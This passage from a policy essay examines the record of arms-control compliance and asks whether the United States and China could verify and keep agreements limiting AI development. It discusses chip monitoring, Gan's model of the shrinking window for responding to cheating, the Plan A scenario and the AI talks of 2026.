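In a 2004 study of ceasefires, which Lippert cites, Page Fortna found that agreements dealing only with arms do not help maintain peace, while outside guarantees and peacekeepers do. The studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by Kaplow and by Fuhrmann and Lupu come closer to measuring compliance, and both suggest that the treaty system reduces the number of weapons programmes. But none of these studies compares how often followers and equals cheat under similar verification, which a proper test of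 the claim about second place would require.

### Is violation the normal outcome?

Several American writers doubt that arms control works. Strauss's essay for the Hoover Institution begins, "The history of arms control agreements is the history of violations." Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute that is sceptical of arms control. The institute published Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), which argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. Codevilla calls arms control agreements "either superfluous, or futile", because a treaty cannot change what governments want.

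Codevilla's argument is hard to disprove because he can call a limit futile if it fails and superfluous if it holds. A fair test would need a hostile state that complied with an agreement requiring it to give up something valuable. Two cases come close. Japan gave up fourteen capital ships in 1922, and Iran cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 97 per cent.

Strauss says that every agreement negotiated among equals has been violated, citing Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union under the London naval treaties. None of the three was equal to Britain or the United States at sea. The Soviet Union signed neither London treaty, though it made a similar agreement with Britain in 1937. Dodge lists Germany among the states that broke the Washington naval agreements, but Germany never joined them. Germany, Italy and Japan certainly cheated, but these mistakes make it harder to distinguish equals from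 followers.

A list of violations also leaves out the limits that states kept, such as the ceilings on Soviet missile launchers, and the agreements that the leader ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal while the other side was keeping the main limits. Dodge argues that the openness of American government makes it nearly impossible for the United States to violate an agreement deliberately, but openness does not stop a president from withdrawing. A rival that has given up weapons in return for a promise may find withdrawal as damaging as cheating.

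Dodge's most recent example is New START, a 2010 treaty that set equal limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026. In 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections, and Russia then suspended its participation. Bonnie Jenkins, the American official responsible for arms control, said there was no evidence that Russia was not complying. Dodge reasonably replies that such evidence is hard to find without inspections. But Russia refused the inspections openly, so the case provides little evidence about how often states cheat in secret.

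Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?*, by contrast, that verified agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the risk of nuclear war and probably kept the arms race from getting worse. The cases here support him on compliance. States mostly kept to limits on things the other side could count, such as battleships, missile launchers and Iran's centrifuges, until one of them openly left the agreement. The INF Treaty partly fits the pattern, since Russia's violation seems to have begun after the inspections ended.

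The evidence for compliance has gaps too. Good compliance may mean only that negotiators asked for little, as Downs and colleagues argued, or that they limited only what was easy to count. Allied inspectors in Germany during the 1920s found many violations that their governments did little to stop. A record of what signatories did also leaves out the states that refused to sign, such as France and China in 1963.

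The two sides also disagree about what success means. Dodge treats the Washington Naval Treaty as one that Japan broke, and Lippert scores it 0.4. Walter Russell Mead calls it one of the most successful arms control treaties of the modern era. He thinks it saved money and kept the United States level with Britain and ahead of everyone else, though it may also have made war more likely by creating an illusion of safety. Edelman, in a paper for CSBA, says it slowed a naval race in the 1920s and blames its collapse on politics. These judgements are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. Japan's false cruiser weights threatened the leader much less than the notice it gave in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

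## How much time secret AI development would leave the other side

An AI agreement could limit some things that a rival can count and others that are hard to observe. It might limit how many chips a country makes or owns, training runs (the large computations that produce new models), or research into better methods.

Chips are the easiest of these to observe. Only a few companies can design the most advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that a grand bargain with China is realistic, but agrees that data centres, chip production and power supplies are easier to observe than ordinary software development.

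Like a missile silo, a large data centre takes a long time to build and cannot move. But SALT I counted launchers and not the warheads on each missile, and satellite photographs of data centres have a similar weakness, because they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To check a limit on training runs, inspectors would need access to the building, its records or its equipment.

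Research is more like laboratory biology, because a small team can test an idea on a modest number of chips, and the same work may improve a permitted product. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons work inside institutes that also made vaccines, and a ban on certain kinds of AI research would face a similar problem. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario, argued that governments can control chips and factories much more competently than algorithms because chips and factories are physical objects.

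If research continues, a cap on chips restrains less each year, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. Scott Alexander warns in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a dangerous model might eventually need no more hardware than a university owns. Counting large data centres would then be of little use.

### What the verification proposals say is not ready

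*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is one of the main surveys of how to verify such agreements. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It covers how to find AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that safety tests examine the right model.

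For the first task, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would require less access, but they need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart found the second task difficult. A data centre could account for how its chips were used over time and let the other side rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but no such computers exist yet. The third task also depends on the science of testing AI models, which they describe as still in its early stages.

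They concluded that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that most of the methods they reviewed require years of research first. Both can be true because physical access can often replace missing technology, although access is the concession governments have historically been least willing to make.

The most detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They restrict it to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so it would not cover small experiments. The scheme has six layers:

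| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Most detailed view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Could work with existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
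| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | May need no consent from the other side | Hard for third parties to check |

Each layer is meant to provide largely independent evidence, so that several moderate chances of detection combine into a high one. Nobody knows the real chances, but if each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in time, six independent layers would catch it 88 per cent of the time. The three that rely on people would catch it 66 per cent of the time on their own. In the basic model of cheating, where the threshold was 75 per cent, all six layers together would deter the follower, but those three alone would not.

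Only the three human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues say that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still need reliable ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and that a group of chips ran only the work its owner declared. Governments and companies would then have to build the devices, test them in pilot programmes and pay skilled attackers to look for flaws.

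Much of this research aims to reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. The devices would analyse a company's models, data and code without revealing them to the other side, like the missile-factory sensor under the 1987 treaty. If the devices worked, honest states would have less reason to refuse them, but the two governments would still have to trust them.

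Alexander says the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to be ready. He contributed to the scenario and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, so he is well informed but not neutral. Friedman reports a less encouraging assessment from Plan A itself, in which core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track.

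### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate compares released models, so it excludes any stronger ones that companies keep for internal use. Distillation may also have narrowed the gap, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast Chinese companies would progress alone.

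Other estimates of the lead are based on judgement. The AI Futures Project assumes four to eight months. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates "perhaps an 8-month lead" and says it is unclear whether the gap will grow or shrink.

None of these figures measures the response window. A seven-month gap means that Chinese models match what American ones could do seven months earlier, but the time China would need to catch up if American companies stopped depends on how many chips it has and how much it learns from the leader.

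### Gan's model of a shrinking window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to calculate how long the response window would be and how it would change during a pause. The November preprint has a leader and a follower, and the follower progresses in two ways. It does its own research at a speed a, and it picks up ideas from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

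T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

The follower copies quickly at first because there is a lot to copy, then more slowly as the gap closes. By the end it has only its own research, so catching a leader that has halted takes longer than it would at the follower's initial pace. If copying initially provides about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, catching up takes twice as long.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both numbers are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and used to fit the model. Gan then uses the model to calculate how the 12-month catch-up time changes during a pause.

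Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year of compliance faces the same gap as on the first day but has four times as much compute. It needs 8.6 months to close the gap instead of 12, and after two years of compliance it needs 5.7.

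Gan gives each government the same payoffs to find out when the agreement would fail. A joint pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A government that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race again. In the basic cheating model, B (the gain from cheating undetected) is therefore 0.7 and L (the loss from being caught) is 1.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent.

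Inspectors therefore need a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret programme before it catches up. If the catch-up time halves, monitoring has to be twice as intensive to maintain that chance, and it costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs it more than that.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
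|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, the agreement is no longer self-enforcing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating not worth the risk for the follower, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A leader that expects a successful breakout to be decisive would probably want much better protection. By Gan's formula, limiting the chance of success to 10 per cent on the first day would take six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

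### What moves the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that the result, month 18.9, is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. Changing a single assumption can move the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
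| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned three-year pause. The model stops applying after month 31.8, because from then on the leader is due to restart before a cheater could catch up.

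Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause, and inspectors check that it does. This does not slow a secret programme, but in Gan's simulation it reduces the risk of a catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk assumed in the payoffs, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has slightly less to gain by cheating and slightly more to lose, and is willing to pay a little more for inspectors. These changes extend the agreement by more than six months. Checking the research would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement would still last longer unless those costs rose by more than about 27 per cent.

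The size of the initial gap matters at least as much. If copying always provided the same share of the follower's progress, the follower would take eight to 28 months to close a gap in Epoch's range of four to 14 months. Eight months is barely more than the 6.9 months the example requires, so an agreement signed when the gap was only four months would soon fail.

In one version, Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulation, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Iklé worried that an injured government would hesitate to respond to cheating, and in this version the leader would be right to hesitate, because restarting the race would be worse than tolerating the cheating. For the first six months, its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less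 dangerous and the threat more believable, but the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. Gan points out that in the main example, the follower can overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. If only getting there first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The model also probably understates the drawbacks of inspection, because it leaves out other secrets inspectors might learn.

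The model's finding that later cheating leaves the other side less time is more credible than any particular date, because it depends on fewer assumptions. It does assume that compute keeps growing. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, a follower that cheated in the second year would be no faster than one that cheated on the first day. A chip freeze is the most useful limit in the model and one of the easier ones to verify.

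### A secret project with few chips

In the scenario Plan A, the United States and China agree to put almost all of the world's AI chips under joint monitoring, so a country that cheated would have to rely mainly on chips it had hidden. In the branch where China tries this, Plan A gives the project a "less than 10%" chance of both staying secret and progressing fast enough to win, according to a passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. Alexander says Plan A's authors expect a hidden project to need more than a decade.

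The estimate rests mainly on compute, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world is projected to have about 200 million of these by the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. The secret project would have about 500,000, or one for every 200 that others use for that purpose.

The project's technical supplement is less precise. According to a passage quoted under *additional research for plan a*, a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, before allowing for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, three times the figure in the branch. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and might miss the rest.

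A follower needs 12 months in Gan's example and over a decade in Plan A. The estimates differ partly because Gan's follower only has to catch up with a paused leader, while Plan A's secret project has to go well beyond that point. They also make different assumptions about the cheat's resources. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters. Only the first figure below is Gan's own, and the others apply the formula to new assumptions.

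| Secret project that starts six months behind | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Gan's follower, whose own research is equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute | 12 |
| The same follower, if it can copy nothing | about 20 |
| The same, if it also gets no new chips | about 39 |
| The same, with only 0.5% of the leader's compute | about 72 |

Catching up alone would take six years, so the paper's estimate of a decade to reach superintelligence is plausible under its assumptions. But the hidden chips might not last that long. One commenter on the launch post believed most AI chips fail after about five years.

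Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project could read about each new method. Plan A would therefore restrict new algorithms and have permitted progress come mostly from adding chips, which a secret project cannot copy. If that restriction failed, the project would need much less time than the table's estimate.

The governments might also miss more chips than they expect. Western estimates of the Soviet germ weapons programme were apparently ten times too low. If governments underestimated the number of hidden chips by as much, the secret project would have 5 per cent of the leader's compute and would catch up in about 23 months instead of 72. Such a large error is less likely with chips, which are easier to trace than microbes because the factories keep sales records, but nobody has ever tried to count all the chips.

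The AI Futures Project's researchers write in *additional research for plan a* that many of them had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially unsure. They worry much more about a deal that starts after AI can do most of the work of AI research, because a secret project would then have less progress left to make. The 10 per cent estimate applies to a deal that starts about a year before that point and that the United States enforces competently.

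### Does slowing the leader reward a cheat?

The authors conclude from their estimate that a secret project would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that signing and cheating would be "a win for China no matter the outcome", because even if the project failed, the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime. On this view, China is much more likely to cheat than the authors suppose.

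The objection is partly right. A follower that expects to lose an open race benefits from any pause, so it has a good reason to sign. But it gets the same benefit by complying honestly, without risking discovery. When it decides whether to cheat, it has to compare a secret project with honest compliance. Discovery could end the pause that was helping it, so slowing the leader gives the follower something to lose, which raises L.

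This reply works only if the leader discovers the cheating early and responds. A state caught cheating in the sixth year has still had the benefit of six years of American restraint, and if the leader complains but does not restart, the cheating state loses almost nothing. Russia gained years in this way under the INF Treaty. A project with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth attempting only if the gain from success (B) is more than nine times the loss from failure (L), but even a small gain meets that condition when L is close to zero.

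Even if a secret project never won the race in secret, it could prepare the follower to leave the agreement openly, as hidden work did in several earlier cases. A few hundred thousand hidden chips would add little to a country's total, but researchers could use them to develop methods that the country would later run on all its chips. Neither Gan's model nor the 10 per cent estimate measures that advantage.

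The danger is greater if both countries have spent the pause building data centres. Tom Davidson, a critic whom the AI Futures Project cites, calls this extra compute "dry tinder", because a government that broke the agreement could quickly redirect it to forbidden work. The project considers it a serious alternative to change Plan A so that it limits chips more and algorithms less. That would leave both countries with less compute to redirect, but it would also make hidden chips more valuable. In reply to a similar proposal, one of the scenario's authors said that 100,000 secret chips would give little advantage in a world full of data centres, but might give a real one in a world that had dismantled most of them.

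## Which AI agreements a rival might accept and keep

By early December 2026 the United States and China had announced several understandings about AI. None limited how far or how fast either country could develop it, so nobody has seen whether either government would keep such a limit.

A future agreement between the United States and China could take one of four broad forms. Both countries could halt where they are, which would keep China behind. They could accept the same ceiling, set above what either has now. The United States could let China catch up in return for limits on both. Or the two countries could leave development unrestricted and agree only on conduct, such as what to do when an AI system causes harm in the other country.

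### A halt that keeps China behind

An AI halt would put China in roughly the same position as the nuclear test bans did. China refused the 1963 ban and signed the 1996 one only after it had probably obtained the warhead it most needed. If it acted the same way again, China would refuse an AI halt or delay signing until its models were good enough for its purposes.

Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to AI, because a modest arsenal can deter a much larger one. Nobody knows whether second-best AI would offer similar protection, and if it did not, China would find a halt harder to keep than the test ban. But refusing a halt might also hurt China more than refusing the test ban would have. American nuclear tests did not make Chinese bombs harder to build, but a company with the best AI can use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead. If Chinese leaders expected that, they might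 accept second place for the reason Japan did in 1922, to restrain a leader they could not outbuild.

### An equal ceiling

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario would have the American and Chinese governments cap AI capability and raise the cap together over time. Existing companies would keep training models, but only in monitored data centres. The governments would pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most capable humans, while researchers worked out how to make stronger systems safe. The project thinks China would agree because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

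The closest precedent for a ceiling on AI capability is the limits on American and Soviet missile launchers, which both sides mostly respected. But each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, whereas AI capability has no agreed unit. The superpowers argued for years over what made a missile "heavy", and they would have such arguments constantly under a ceiling on AI capability.

In an example from Plan A, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. *AI 2040*, the critical essay on the plan, objects that states sign agreements partly to have better ways of settling disputes than this. It adds that any procedure acceptable to one government would tend to be unacceptable to the other.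 One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

Plan A aims to deter serious cheating by leaving each country's data centres exposed to the other. Friedman describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Either government could then destroy the other's computing power, but would have to expect to lose its own. In theory, this would make L, the loss from being caught, enormous. But a government would hesitate to wreck its own economy over a small violation, so the threat might deter only the largest ones. Friedman also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts, and fears that a false alarm could lead one side to strike first.

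A tie in AI would not guarantee a tie in anything else. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of two economies that start at the same size and use AI to grow by 150 and 100 per cent a year. After ten years, the first would be about nine times the size of the second. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor. This would extend an already intrusive agreement to much of the economy.

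### Letting China catch up

China would need help or time to reach the common ceiling, and Plan A provides both. Friedman says the plan would give China access to algorithms, time for its firms to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier.

The Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 also gave the follower room to grow. Germany kept to the overall ratio while its fleet was far below the limit, then withdrew openly when it planned to exceed that limit. A follower has little reason to cheat while an agreement is improving its position. The greater risk is that the follower leaves once it has what it wanted, when the leader can no longer take back the research it has shared.

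The cases differ in two ways. German shipyards needed years to approach a ceiling of 35 per cent, while Chinese companies might catch up within a year or two. China would also have less to gain by leaving than Germany did, because it would be approaching equality rather than a permanent third of the leader's strength. Even so, the United States would have to make its main concession early and then rely on China's promise for much longer.

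### Could both governments accept the same terms?

Friedman's main objection is that Washington is most likely to reject the concessions Beijing finds most attractive. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

The values used earlier to model cheating (0 for being behind, 3 for being level and 4 for being ahead) show when he would be right. A government signs only if it values the agreement more than an open race, and how much it values a race depends on how well it expects to do and how dangerous it thinks racing is.

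| Value of an open race to the United States | Value of an open race to China | Halt (US 4, China 0) | Tie (US 3, China 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | China refuses | US refuses |
| 2 | 1 | China refuses | Both sign |
| 3.5 | −1 | Both sign | US refuses |
| 2 | −1 | Both sign | Both sign |

Friedman's objection holds in the first row, where both governments are fairly confident about the race. The AI Futures Project expects these governments to become more frightened, which would move them to a lower row.

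The two governments currently seem closer to the first row. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The essay's author makes a similar point about China's confidence, noting that the country already leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. The Plan A author accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it expected to catch up, but said the United States would then have more reason to want one.

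*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump told CBS in November he did not mind guardrails, but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. In the same interview he said that the United States was "leading number one" and that China had no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. A president with these views might accept a halt, but would find it hard to accept an agreement designed to let China catch up.

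Inspections would also make a tie worth less than 3 to China. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that exposed their research, constrained their armed forces and loosened the Party's grip on power. He reports that Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

### Building a bigger American lead first

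Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants the United States to widen its lead before it bargains. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but says they are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and that the Chinese government would use leading AI for repression. The argument may be right, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from these policies.

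A bigger lead would give the United States more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, a follower needs about twice the length of the lead to catch up with a leader that has halted, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would take two to four years to close.

The record offers less support for the idea that a large lead persuades a rival to negotiate. The Soviet Union refused nuclear limits when the United States had a monopoly and accepted them after it had narrowed the gap, and China did much the same with test bans. Japan's case supports Anthropic's argument better, because in 1922 Japan signed an agreement with a leader that could outbuild it. But Japan also obtained American concessions on ships and Pacific bases. A wider lead would probably produce an agreement only if the United States made concessions on that scale. Without them, China would have good reason to think that the United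 States meant to use its lead to dictate terms.

### Would the United States keep its word?

A leader can also be tempted to cheat. In the earlier model, a 20 per cent chance of timely detection was enough to deter a state that was already level, but only because that state valued an open race at −1. If the United States instead values a race at 2, because it expects to do well in one, it loses only 1 if it is caught cheating on a tie. The chance of detection needed to deter it then rises to 50 per cent. Under an equal ceiling, inspectors might therefore need to be more vigilant in the United States than in China.

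American companies already keep some models for internal use, and a secret programme could build on these. But employees, journalists or congressional investigators might expose it. The United States would be more likely to withdraw openly than to cheat, as it did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Iran deal.

The United States' political system makes long-term promises hard to keep. Friedman notes that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the consent of the Senate. He also cites an estimate in Plan A that the agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

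China has recent reasons to worry about this. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, and quotes an economist, Guo Shan, who thinks this left Trump less able to keep his promises. Another analyst told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line officials. If so, China may prefer to deal with him, but it cannot expect the arrangement to outlast him.

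### Chip controls alongside the talks

The United States has been restricting Chinese AI while talking to China about the risks of AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, it announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

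These controls hold China back without its consent, so evading them may break American law but is not cheating on an agreement. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which the controls did not then prevent. Chinese companies clearly use the gaps in rules that others impose on them, but this is weaker evidence of how China would treat a limit it had negotiated.

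Chip controls could make an agreement more attractive to China by worsening its prospects in a race. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. The controls seem to give the United States some leverage. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says stopping further controls is very important for China.

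A punishment already in force cannot deter cheating, as the United States found with its sanctions on Iran. Friedman suggests relaxing some chip controls as long as China complies with an agreement. China would then have something to lose by cheating, but more chips would also let it break out of the agreement faster.

Chip sales may not remain a valuable inducement. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that these companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it succeeds, chip sales will give it less reason to cooperate, and the United States will have to count chips from factories whose sales records it cannot see.

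KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but worries that China would then make its own. He has suggested selling it Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China behind, as a halt would, but without any promise from China.

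### Rules on conduct, and the talks of 2026

Everything the two governments have announced so far belongs to the fourth design, which regulates conduct and leaves development free.

| Date in 2026 | What emerged on AI | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Talks on guardrails, nothing signed | Whether either side wanted binding terms |
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
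| 19 November, Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | What counts as involvement, and who would check |
| 20 November, Washington | Trump announced future "joint guardrails" | Their content, timing and application |

*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) describes the disappointing result in May. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet that gives the September terms. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

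The incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Experts told VOA that it might cover an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyber attack that shut down a hospital. But the hotline connected leaders who controlled their own missiles, while an AI accident may begin inside a company that has not told its government. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. A government that reports an accident may reveal what its AI can do, so even this modest arrangement involves some of the conflict between openness and secrecy that makes inspections difficult.

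Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed an accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not bind China or cap what the companies build.

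The military understanding is looser still. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must make decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations, but outsiders could not check whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. China's alleged violations of the 2015 hacking pledge show that a promise about conduct may do little to restrain a state when the other side cannot observe that conduct.

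The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposed binding limits in *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay written the week before the May summit. The essay recommends dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms instead. It warns that a rival might leave a binding agreement and build freely, as Japan did after giving notice in 1934, or cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, and that the honest party would then have restrained itself for nothing.

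The germ weapons case supports R Street's warning about secrecy. It is weaker evidence that the treaty disadvantaged the United States, because the country had already decided to give up its own germ weapons. Japan's exit fits the warning less well, because it also freed the other members from the limits, and American shipyards later far outbuilt Japan's. R Street also says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Chips are a rough equivalent, though counting them measures a country's potential rather than its models' actual abilities.

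Friedman reaches a less restrictive conclusion. He would begin with notifications, shared tests for particular dangers and limited access to declared civilian data centres, then add concessions that either side could reverse. Bessent's plans for the dialogue overlap with these first steps. Before the Shenzhen summit, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The countries would need tests that both accepted if they ever wanted to limit capability. But keeping these small promises would be weak evidence that either country would keep a large one.

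Trump's "joint guardrails" could be more ambitious, but his other statements make that doubtful. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the two leaders sounded in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he said AI might be "too super" and announced the guardrails, but in the same appearance urged American communities to accept more data centres.

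The two presidents may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, so they will also have trade to discuss.
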